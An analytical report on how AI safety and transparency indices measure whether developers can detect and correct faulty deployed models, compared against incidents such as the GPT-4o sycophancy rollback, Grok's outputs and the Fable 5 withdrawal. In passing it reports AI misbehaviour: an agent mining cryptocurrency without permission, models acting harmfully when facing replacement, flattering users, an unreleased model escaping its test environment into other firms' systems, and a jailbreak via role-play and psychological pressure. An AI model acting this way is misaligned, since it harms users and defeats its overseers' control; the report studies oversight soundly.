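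Most of the published comments are about the harm itself, including wrongful-death suits involving OpenAI and Google and child safety at Meta. In one comment, reviewers praised Alibaba's correction of an agent that had begun mining cryptocurrency without permission, saying the company had "properly addressed it". The agent was still in training, so even this example provides little evidence about correcting a model that customers are using.

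The Future of Life Institute warns that the domain probably understates harm, because benchmarks and documented incidents miss effects that are hard to measure or to trace to one company. It plans to cover more of these effects in later editions. That would make the domain a better measure of harm, but if the institute added indicators to do so, the incident indicator would make up a smaller share of the domain.

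### Incident reporting and the legal deadlines

Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications covers whether a company has promised to tell governments, other developers or the public about serious incidents, and whether it has done so. Such incidents include near misses, large-scale misuse and the discovery that a model has abilities that threaten national security. In its notes on best practice, the institute asks for clear commitments on specific kinds of incident, with written procedures for classifying them and escalating them internally.

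Anthropic describes the most complete procedure. Its staff collect possible incidents through several channels, an "AI Incident Commander" takes charge, specialists join a response team, and the company reports to the authorities by the legal deadline. In the Winter 2025 sheet, the Future of Life Institute had found no framework at Anthropic for reporting serious incidents. The new procedure refers to Californian and European law, so the company probably wrote it, or at least published it, because of legislation.

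OpenAI said in its survey response that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body, but it has published nine reports since February 2024 on malicious uses it disrupted. Google DeepMind "aims" to inform governments if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability and poses a serious risk that safeguards do not cover. Meta plans to update its public report on a model after a major incident. The institute found no commitment by xAI or Mistral to notify governments.

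Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In February 2026 the Forum reported that its members had done so, but it did not say which companies had shared what.

For the three Chinese companies, the sheet lists national rules instead of company policies. Under rules from 2023, providers must promptly remove unlawful AI-generated content, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute notes that these rules are not directly about catastrophic risks. But they require providers to change the model, while the American and European rules in the same part of the file mainly require them to report.

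The institute included those American and European rules as reference points and left reviewers free to decide how to use them. It summarises the deadlines as follows:

| Rules | Event | First report | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Updates every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | None listed |
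| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe so; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | None listed |

The two state laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. A breach of the model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls counts if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and clearly raises catastrophic risk. A chatbot giving bad advice about mixing medicines would probably not count.

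Under the state laws, the reporting deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident, so a company that is slow to detect one does not miss a deadline. Neither deadline requires a fix. In the earlier example, the company noticed the fault on day 21 and rolled the model back on day 24. If the fault had been serious enough to report but posed no imminent danger to life, the New York report would have been due on day 24 and the Californian report on day 36, 12 days after the rollback. A company could therefore meet every reporting deadline and still be slow to correct its models.

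The EU Code addresses correctability more directly. Companies that sign it agree to look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them. Their reports to the authorities must include a timeline, the root cause and the corrective action. These reports would be much better evidence than press accounts or company policies, if graders were allowed to read them.

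The panel's published comments on Information Sharing deal mainly with the disclosure of system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives its model), lobbying, and leaders' public statements. OpenAI received a B- in this domain despite having no notification policy, though the institute recommends that it commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold.

### Monitoring and the authority to halt

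Risk Treatment, which the Future of Life Institute takes from SaferAI, covers a company's safeguards and how the company monitors them. For companies with frameworks, reviewers see side-by-side summaries of the relevant passages.

The summaries vary in how much they cover released models. Anthropic's mentions monitoring after launch, automated detection, intelligence about attackers and payments to outsiders who find flaws. Google DeepMind's describes how incidents found after release lead to changes in its tools, training and policies. OpenAI's entry on continuous monitoring concerns tests and internal reports that come before deployment. In its framework, Meta calls for research into "more advanced methods" of monitoring models after release, which suggests that it does not consider the present methods good enough.

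Reviewers do not discuss these differences in their published comments on the frameworks. They concentrate on risk thresholds, which companies rarely express in numbers, and on who has the authority to act. The grading scale for this domain directs them to much the same topics, because it covers risk identification, thresholds, mitigations and governance, but not detection or repair after release.

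The comments on authority still help in judging correctability. Reviewers criticised Google DeepMind for "a lack of clear decision-making authority", including about who could halt a deployment. The institute also found no dedicated risk executive, board-level risk committee or audit function in the company's framework.

Meta's written policy is clearer than Google DeepMind's about who makes deployment decisions. Meta's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether a model needs more testing or safeguards and can approve its deployment. Google DeepMind still has the higher grade for Safety Frameworks, a C against Meta's C-. Reviewers weighed the whole framework, so readers can't infer from these grades which company could more readily order a withdrawal.

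Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions covers whether a developer can detect and prevent harm from models used inside the company that are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals the developer did not intend. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have published commitments of varying detail, and Z.ai described its safeguards in the survey. Some of the same tools could help find faults in released models, but a company may monitor its staff's use much more closely than its customers' use.

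In its comments on Existential Safety, the panel is sceptical of detection in general. One reviewer objected to relying on research into models' inner workings as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". This objection is strong when the danger is an irreversible loss of control, but weaker for ordinary faults in released models, where earlier detection can prevent most of the harm. A panel that thinks mainly about extreme risks may therefore undervalue detection's role in correcting deployed models.

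### Weakened pledges to pause

The panel's most prominent finding in 2026 was that four companies had weakened their pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute sets out the changes:

| Company | Earlier pledge | Pledge in the 2026 evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To pause scaling or delay new models whenever its safety procedures could not keep up | To delay "as needed", until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
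| OpenAI | To deploy only models whose risk is "medium" or below after safeguards | To halt development at the "critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards; it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It "would" put deployment or development on hold (version 1.0); its response "may involve" doing so (version 2.0) | No commitment to pause (versions 3.0 and 3.1) |
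| Meta | "Stop" at the critical level and "Do not release" at the high level | "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations" |

Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, and that strong measures by one company alone could be counterproductive. One reviewer answered that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In a comment the Future of Life Institute published with the index, Russell said that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

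These pledges mostly concern new models, not ones already in use. Anthropic argues that if one company pauses training, a less careful rival may take the lead. This argument is much weaker for withdrawing a faulty model, because that stops the model's harm whatever rivals do, although some customers may move to a product with faults of its own. A company that makes its pause conditional on competitors therefore has no good reason to make its rollback policy conditional too.

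The changes show how quickly written commitments can weaken. Google DeepMind's went from "would" to "may" and then disappeared. The changes had a limited effect on the ranking, since Anthropic still has the best grade for Safety Frameworks. Reviewers may have judged that the rest of Anthropic's framework outweighed the change, but individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers deducted.

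### Open weights as a point in a company's favour

The User Privacy indicator in Current Harms covers whether a company trains its models on users' conversations by default, and whether users can run powerful models privately. The Future of Life Institute counts downloadable weights as evidence that they can. This makes sense for privacy, because a hospital that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send patients' data to the developer. But once the hospital has downloaded the weights, the developer cannot restrict, roll back or withdraw that copy.

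Open weights also count in a company's favour under Supporting External Safety Research, in the Existential Safety domain, because they give outside researchers deep access to a model. They count against the company under Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning, in Current Harms, because people can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. With equal weighting, the two favourable indicators are worth 1/54 and 1/24 of the overall score, and the unfavourable one is worth 1/54. None of the 37 indicators directly covers whether a developer could recall a faulty model.

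Mistral's complaint to Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers is therefore hard to accept as a description of the method. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, the three companies that release the weights of their most capable models, all score badly, but none has published its own safety framework. Individual reviewers may still have marked Mistral down for its open releases, but Mistral cannot find out because the institute keeps their grades confidential.

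## Disclosure checklists on deprecation, version changes and monitoring

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about whether they have made particular information public, with one point for each yes. This requires much less judgment from graders than an expert panel's assessment does. The scorers do not assess the quality of the underlying practices. As with SaferAI's ratings, a company earns nothing for an excellent model withdrawal procedure if it does not publish it.

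Stanford CRFM's original scoring rules, from 2023, gave a point to companies that either described how they tracked the use of their models or disclosed that they did not monitor a channel. Companies could earn another point by reporting that they offered users no redress for harm. These rules suit a transparency index, because a customer who knows that nobody is monitoring a model's use can take precautions, but they would not make sense in a safety index.

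### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The first edition had separate items on versions, change logs and deprecation. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 items, but 14 developers now supplied their own reports as evidence. For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) kept only nine items unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones.

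| Subject | 2023 and 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Does the company identify each version and say whether it can change? | One item covers versioning and deprecation together |
| Change log | Does the company publish a description of each change? | Still a separate item |
| Deprecation | Does the company explain what deprecation means and what users should do? | Part of the versioning item |
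| Usage monitoring | Does the company describe how it tracks use in each channel? | No separate item; the nearest ones concern enforcement of usage rules |
| User feedback | One item on the means of giving feedback, another on a summary of it | One item covers both |
| Incidents | No separate item | One item on security incidents, another on misuse |
| Redress for harm | Does the company offer any, or admit that it does not? | No separate item |

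The versioning item matters for correction because outsiders need to know which model they are testing. To earn the point in 2023, a company had to guarantee that a fixed version number always meant the same model, or label the version as one that might change. A researcher could then report a fault in version 2.1 and later check whether version 2.2 still had it. FINOS's *Foundation Model Versioning*, part of a guide to AI risks for the financial industry, warns that a provider's updates can also undermine a customer's testing if the customer gets no notice and cannot stay on the version it tested.

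The same guarantee can slow corrections. If a version never changes, the developer has to put the repair into a new version, and customers who stay on the old one still have the fault.

Under the 2023 rule on deprecation, a company could earn the point if there was no risk of deprecation, for instance because it had released the model's weights. This helps customers who want to keep using the model, but it means the rule rewarded something that hinders correction, since the developer cannot withdraw the released copies. Open weights alone were no longer enough in 2025, when DeepSeek and Meta were both scored on models whose weights they had released and neither earned the point for versioning and deprecation.

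### How the main developers scored in 2025

The scores below are for each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as Claude 4, o3 or Grok 3. These companies have all released newer models since. IBM is in the table because it had the highest total, 95 out of 100. The last two columns convert the paper's percentages into numbers of items.

| Company | Change log | Versioning and deprecation | Post-deployment monitoring (7 items) | Acceptable use policy (5 items) |
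|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | Yes | 7 | 4 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 5 | 3 |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 4 | 5 |
| Google | Yes | Yes | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | Yes | No | 2 | 2 |
| xAI | Yes | No | 0 | 3 |

All 13 companies in the index earned the point for a change log, so that item does not distinguish between them. However, Wan and colleagues name six that do not disclose a versioning protocol: Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

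Amazon disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024. In 2024 it said it would tell customers about new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. In 2025 it acknowledged that it did not publish a versioning protocol for its newer Nova models, though its cloud service still assigned each model a lifecycle stage. Customers may well still get the same notice, but outsiders can no longer hold Amazon to a published promise.

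The monitoring group's name is a little misleading. Its seven items cover payments to people who find flaws, a process for reporting flaws, legal protection for good-faith researchers, disclosure of security incidents, disclosure of misuse, coordination with governments, and user feedback. None covers how a company monitors its own model, although SaferAI has criteria for this. The closest items are two of the five in the acceptable-use group, which cover how a company enforces its rules and whether it publishes enforcement statistics.

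Small score differences in this group can reflect minor differences in disclosure. OpenAI scores one point higher than Anthropic on monitoring only because it published fuller terms for its bug bounty. The bug bounty item is one of just two in the whole index on which OpenAI discloses enough and Anthropic does not, and the only one in the monitoring group. The lead does not show that OpenAI notices faults sooner.

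Only Anthropic received full marks on acceptable use. Every company earned the two points for stating who may use the model and for what. Meta earned only those two, with none for describing its enforcement or publishing enforcement figures.

OpenAI disclosed less about enforcement than in the index's previous edition. In 2024 the index could draw on the GPT-4 system card (a public report on the model), which described automated detection, human reviewers, warnings, suspensions, bans and investigations of unusual traffic. The corresponding passage for o3 mentions little beyond the model's ability to refuse to use its image tool. OpenAI almost certainly did not stop enforcing its rules, since it has published a series of reports on malicious uses that it disrupted, so the reduced disclosure is weak evidence of a change in practice.

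Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned no points on any of the seven monitoring items. Their users may still have somewhere to complain, because a company earns the feedback point only if it also publishes a summary of the complaints. The zeros may also partly reflect who wrote the reports. Stanford's team had to assemble them for these four companies, and on 22% of the items about a model's use and effects, only companies that wrote their own reports earned points. Still, xAI's zero suggests that someone who found a serious fault in Grok 3 would have had little public guidance on how to report it or whether xAI might sue.

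IBM's perfect score on monitoring is the clearest example of the checklist's limits. IBM has the best published arrangements for learning about faults, but it cannot switch off a faulty copy of its flagship model, Granite 3.3, once someone has downloaded the open weights.

Counted broadly, 11 of the 100 items relate to correction: the change log, versioning and deprecation, the seven on monitoring and the two on enforcement. None covers whether a developer could roll a model back, how long that would take, or whether the developer has ever tried.

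### AI Lab Watch and the Berkeley assessment

AI Lab Watch also relies on public information, but it gives credit for what companies do about extreme risks, not only for what they disclose. Stein-Perlman (2025) weighted the categories and their criteria by current importance for safety and by how much a reader could learn from them. He called the weights and many of the scores "largely judgment calls" and warned that the criteria left out important things that are hard to measure.

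The last version of the scorecard had seven categories: risk assessment, prevention of scheming (models secretly working against their developers), support for safety research, prevention of misuse, preparation for extreme security, information sharing, and planning. None is about correcting a model after release, though misuse prevention and information about incidents come closest. A company could therefore greatly improve its rollback procedure without any obvious effect on its total score.

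The security category bears indirectly on correction, because a developer cannot withdraw a stolen model from the thief. It covers protection against the most capable state hackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. According to Stein-Perlman, no company scored above 5%, and five of the seven scored zero. These scores mean only that the companies had shown little public preparation against such attackers. They don't imply that theft is easy today, because the standard is very demanding.

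In April 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against high-priority practices for general-purpose AI. eWeek reports that the four companies followed the practices to varying degrees, and that the researchers called for better documentation and controls in areas including risk assessment and the management of models after release.

The practices probably derive from Berkeley's own risk-management profile, which adapts a framework from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's framework is unusually direct about correction. Under it, organisations should assign responsibility for deactivating a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and have the means to do so. Their monitoring plans should also cover incident response, recovery and decommissioning. If the Berkeley researchers applied those parts in full, they came closer to asking about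 correctability than the transparency index does. A general call for better management after release doesn't show whether the weakness lies in the monitoring, the power to deactivate or just the paperwork.

### Notice periods and emergency withdrawal

The transparency index rightly treats a deprecation policy as a benefit to customers, since a business that has built a product on a model needs time to test the replacement. In 2025, Anthropic's developer documentation promised at least 60 days' notice before the company retired a publicly released model.

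The same promise would be a serious problem if it applied to faulty models. In the earlier example of bad medical advice, the fault caused 50 bad conversations a day. A 60-day notice period would add 3,000 more, over twice the 1,200 caused in the original 24 days. Even if the developer released a corrected version immediately and 80% of use moved to it that day, the old version would cause another 600 bad conversations before it was shut down.

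A developer can avoid this by reserving the right to skip the notice when safety requires it. Whether its contracts include this exception is much more informative about correctability than the length of the notice. A grader who rewards longer notice might favor a company that has limited its own ability to correct a model quickly.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with no real warning on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Many users were attached to the older model and complained, and OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers within days. Developers had access to GPT-4o through OpenAI's API throughout. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

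The first retirement was poor customer service, but it is fairly encouraging evidence of correctability, and better evidence than a written policy, because OpenAI removed a model from a service with hundreds of millions of users in a day and restored it soon afterwards. However, OpenAI had chosen the date and had a successor running at full scale. In a real emergency, the company might have to act at night, with an incomplete diagnosis and no replacement ready.

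The reversal also shows that users can put a company under a lot of pressure to restore a model. OpenAI had little reason to resist complaints about a product decision. It would have had a much better reason if it had withdrawn GPT-4o over a dangerous fault, but the same people would probably have complained, and some would not have believed the explanation.

### Preserved models and old models still on sale

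In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A rollback needs the earlier version's weights, but preserving them doesn't guarantee that Anthropic could run that version at full scale.

Anthropic made the promise partly because some of its models had taken harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement. Preservation could also help with correction by making models less inclined to resist replacement, but that is only a hope so far.

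Keeping an old model in storage is different from keeping it in service. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but left it available to paying users of its app and, on request, to developers. In August, several older models, including Opus 3, turned out to have weak safeguards against sexual content.

DoNews' *Claude Opus 4.6 被曝易遭越狱生成露骨色情内容*, an automatically generated news brief, attributes the original test to TechCrunch, which asked Claude Opus 4.6 directly for explicit material ten times. The model complied every time. An anonymous British researcher had also bypassed the safeguards through long role-play and psychological pressure, such as accusing the model of a sexual double standard. This method worked on Opus 4.6, Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5 but failed on the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.

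The newer models were therefore better protected, but Anthropic kept selling the older ones. Begeek's *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (2026) notes that developers could still reach all three vulnerable models through Anthropic's own interface, and two of them through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms. Anthropic acknowledged the risk but described such bypasses as low in harm, and said it was improving its safeguards with each new version.

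That choice may be defensible. Withdrawing three models would disrupt many customers who don't use them for sexual content, and a company can't withdraw a product over every successful trick. Begeek's worry about children is a reason to take the fault more seriously, particularly where a business has built a public app on one of these models.

The case matters for grading because fixing the next model is easy to mistake for correcting the current one. Releasing a better version reduces the harm only as fast as customers switch to it. A company could have a published versioning protocol, an orderly retirement schedule and a complete archive of its old models, and still sell a model with a known fault for months.

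### What outsiders can do with disclosures

A disclosure checklist is good at establishing which tools outsiders have. Version numbers let them say exactly which model has a fault, and a promise of legal protection makes it safer to look for one. They know whom to tell if the company publishes a reporting process, and a change log may show them whether it has responded. Anyone can check the score by looking up the documents. If the items stay similar enough to compare, repeated editions also show when companies withdraw information, as in the Amazon and OpenAI examples.

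Outsiders sometimes get results with this kind of information. In June 2026, Anthropic dropped a policy that had secretly limited the use of its new model for AI research, after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic was reversing its own policy rather than repairing an accidental fault, but the case still shows why disclosure matters. While the limits were secret, a researcher who got a poor answer had no good way to tell whether Anthropic had restricted the model or the model was bad at the task.

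Independent researchers, journalists and small customers usually have only what the company publishes and what they can find by testing the model themselves. Outside correction doesn't always require public disclosure, since a regulator can act on confidential reports and a large customer can complain privately.

The company still has to act on the reports it receives. Begeek writes that the researcher who found the bypass in the older Claude models seems to have received no real answer after reporting it. A company earns a point on the transparency index for clearly defining a reporting process, whether or not anybody replies to the reports. The index could add an item for publishing how many reports a company receives, how long it takes to respond, and how many reports lead to a change in a released model. This would not be a large step, since the 2025 edition already includes statistics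 on the enforcement of usage rules.

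## What real rollbacks, withdrawals and incidents show

Four corrections to released models since April 2025 have enough public detail to date the main steps. OpenAI rolled back an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. xAI twice had to restrain its chatbot Grok, first over antisemitic posts and later over sexualised images. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline on a government order. Comparing these dates with the companies' scores gives a rough test of whether higher-scored companies correct faster.

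A fair test of the AI Safety Index uses only grades from before the incident, because a later grade may partly reflect the incident and so can't count as a prediction of it. SaferAI's scores don't have this problem because they are based only on the frameworks.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users the updated GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff watched early use and feedback for two days and could see by Sunday that something was wrong, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Late that night they changed the model's system prompt, which removed much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

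Some users therefore had the faulty version for about five days. Detection took roughly three of those days and the rollback took one. The Sunday patch had already reduced the harm, so most of it probably occurred before OpenAI was sure there was a fault.

OpenAI says it spread the rollback over a day to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. That is plausible for a product with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI cites the episode as a successful use of its rollback mechanism.

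OpenAI could have stopped the update before release. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The company launched it and later called that decision wrong.

OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, which also made it harder to confirm that the rollback had worked. Engineers could check that everyone was back on the old version, but they had no standard test to measure how much less that version flattered users. OpenAI said it would add such tests and let problems of this kind block a launch. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance and that its release notes lacked detail, so users who noticed the change had little to help them explain it.

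### Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

xAI was faster. By its own account, the fault began at about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday 7 July, when a code change brought old instructions back into use for the Grok account on X. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Staff noticed on Tuesday morning. The change had been live for 16 hours when xAI disabled the account, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, which puts the shutdown at about 3 pm.

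If "morning" means between 6 am and noon, detection took 7 to 13 hours, and the decision and the shutdown together took another 3 to 9 hours. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that people could still talk to Grok privately. Keeping private chat available may have been reasonable, since xAI traced the fault to how Grok handled posts on X.

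xAI also looked for the cause. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, the company described running experiments on Grok's instructions to find the lines responsible. One of them told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". xAI then removed the old code and published the new instructions, but its account gives no time at which anyone confirmed that the repair had worked.

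The 16-hour figure depends on xAI being right about the cause. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had already changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling the chatbot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. If that change contributed, the fault began at least a day earlier and xAI was slower to detect it than it says. Anyone who grades xAI on the 16 hours is also accepting its diagnosis, because outsiders can't rerun the experiments.

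### Grok's sexualised images, January 2026

By 4 January xAI had posted a warning that people using Grok to make illegal images would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded them. This shows that xAI knew about the misuse, so detection was not the main problem in this case. The post put responsibility on users and announced no change to the product.

The Future of Life Institute's grading sheet cites an analysis that found Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours. At that rate, each day of delay meant about 160,000 more images. Other researchers estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks, including around 23,000 depicting children.

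The first restriction came by 9 January, when X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. Lawmakers and victims called this "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). But according to TechSpot, the limit only stopped free users from requesting images in public replies to Grok, while the editing tool stayed available on X's desktop site and in its app, and the separate Grok app did not change.

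On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation, and broader limits followed two days later. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) dates the announcement to Wednesday 14 January, while the Future of Life Institute dates it to the 15th, probably because of the time difference. The change may have come earlier on the 14th, since Grok was reportedly already refusing such requests in the EU and the UK by 15:43 GMT, according to *Grok chatbot hosted on X platform said to be rejecting deepfake requests* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2026). The date of a correction can therefore depend on whether a grader uses the announcement or the first sign of a change.

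xAI had said that the Grok account could no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing, and that X would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. Elon Musk, who controls both companies, publicly invited people to try to break the new limits. They did not have to try very hard. On the morning of the 15th, people could reportedly still generate images of real people in swimwear in the UK, France and Belgium, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Later investigations found that the separate Grok app could still make the images and that people could then share them on X.

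Ofcom (2026) welcomed the new measures but kept its investigation open. xAI introduced general limits ten days after its first reply, and outsiders then checked the limits and found them incomplete.

### Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June with safeguards meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets around those safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive then mentioned the jailbreak to US officials on Thursday.

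Officials spent hours early on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5, and at 1 pm Eastern time they gave the company 90 minutes to take it down, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred only foreign nationals from using the model, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so the company cut off everyone.

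Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The model answered at 9:57 pm but was unavailable at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order and about nine hours after the phone call. Of the times in these four cases, only this one was measured directly by an outsider. The error message directed users to the older Opus 4.8, so customers still had a model to use.

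Anthropic can evidently withdraw a model within a day, even one it says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its decision not to do so earlier is much harder to judge. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access.

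A grader would have to decide whether Anthropic or the officials were right before judging whether the company was slow. If the officials were right, a dangerous model stayed in service for most of a day after they had asked Anthropic to remove it. Anthropic had good reason to refuse if, as it argued, there was little to correct.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access on 1 July, more than 18 days after losing it. That period included negotiations that at one point reached an impasse, so it doesn't measure how long the repair took. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter in the meantime that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. A US government testing centre tried both the old and the new safeguards before the model came back.

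Of the cases here, this one has the best-documented check of the fix. However, the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained after the relaunch about restricted coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions.

### A model that escaped its test

Outsiders also noticed the problem first in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model left its test environment and entered the systems of several firms, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) says OpenAI did not notice for several days, by which time Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the FBI. The incident was public by 22 July, so disclosure took about three weeks at most.

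Customers were not using this model, so the episode doesn't show how well OpenAI can roll back a deployed one. It is still worrying for detection, because a company can usually watch a model in its own tests much more closely than one that millions of people are using.

### Did higher-scored companies correct faster?

Where comparable scores exist, the table gives each company's from before the event. For the two cases in 2025, the latest AI Safety Index at the time was the first edition, from 2024. SaferAI's 2024 ratings used a different method, so the table shows its July 2025 ratings for those cases, although they came after OpenAI's rollback and at about the time of Grok's posts.

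| Case | Detection | Decision | Action | Confirmation | FLI grade | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | By 27 April 2025, about 3 days after rollout began | 27–28 April | Patch late on 27 April; rollback from 28 April, about 24 hours | Old version back in use by 2 May; no test results published | D+ | 33% |
| xAI, Grok posts | Morning of 8 July 2025 | 8 July | Account disabled on 8 July, 16 hours after the change | No date published | D- | 18% |
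| xAI, Grok images | By 4 January 2026 | Not published | Partial limit by 9 January; broader limits on 14–15 January | Outsiders found gaps from 15 January | D | About 18% |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | Amazon found the jailbreak by 11 June 2026 | Government order, 12 June, 5:21 pm | Access ended on 12 June, 9:59 pm | New filter tested before the return on 1 July | C+ | 34% |

The scores don't correspond to how quickly developers act. In 2025 xAI had lower scores than OpenAI on both indices, but it detected and stopped its fault sooner. Anthropic had the highest scores and carried out a withdrawal within hours, but only after the government had made the decision.

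xAI's two cases are the most informative comparison, because the company and its scores were nearly the same in both. It shut down the Grok account within hours of noticing the posts, yet it took ten days to bring in general limits on images. That difference is larger than any difference between companies in the table. One plausible explanation is that the antisemitic posts were an embarrassment with no commercial value, while many people wanted the image tool and X could reserve it for subscribers. Neither index measures how willing a company is to switch off a popular feature.

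DeepSeek, which received an F in 2026, made the fastest repair in the Future of Life Institute's incident record. Security researchers found that anyone on the internet could access one of its databases, which held more than a million records. DeepSeek never replied to them, but it locked the database within about half an hour of their first attempt to contact it. The incident shows that a company can communicate very badly and still fix a problem quickly. It doesn't show that DeepSeek would handle a model fault well, because closing a database is much easier than replacing a model.

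Even a perfect match between scores and speed would have meant little. With three companies, luck alone would produce the same order as their grades one time in six. With five, the chance would fall to one in 120, but all five would need to have had comparable faults.

These faults differed in kind. OpenAI had an earlier version without the new fault. xAI's image tool was doing what users asked, so the company had to decide what to forbid and then enforce it everywhere users could access the product. Anthropic faced a new way around its safeguards and says that no developer can rule out another.

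A common severity scale would let graders compare response times for jailbreaks of similar severity. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The current proposal has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says it will start putting preliminary protections in place immediately after confirming a jailbreak in the most severe category. The scale wouldn't cover flattery or sexualised images.

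None of the four indices measures how long companies take to detect a fault, decide what to do, act and confirm the fix. Action is the easiest step to time from outside, as Willison's script shows. The decision is the hardest to time because only the company knows when someone with authority first saw the evidence and what they chose to do. For each incident, an index could ask when the fault began, when staff noticed it, when the harm stopped and when a test confirmed the fix. Those times still wouldn't cover warnings from before the release, such as those from OpenAI's testers.

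### Incidents that never reach the record

The GPT-4o timeline is public because OpenAI published it. Suppose two developers each have ten similar faults in a year. One publishes eight, while the other publishes none and journalists uncover two. A count of public incidents would make the first developer look four times as bad, although the only difference is how much the public knows.

Disclosure also distorts the record of how quickly companies correct faults. If a company fixes a fault before anyone outside notices, the case will probably never be counted, so the fastest corrections are the most likely to be missing. But companies have more reason to publish a detailed timeline when it makes them look competent. The first bias makes corrections look slower than they are, while the second makes them look faster. Nobody knows which is larger, so graders can't simply adjust for them.

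A case from Canada shows that an incident can stay hidden even after a company has acted on it. OpenAI staff had reportedly flagged a user's conversations as a sign of imminent serious harm and recommended telling the police. The company banned the account but did not alert them. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI failed to detect, and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge eight months after the ban. Before the attack, OpenAI's records would have shown that it had noticed a fault and blocked the user. The company has since apologised and promised to loosen its criteria for contacting the police.

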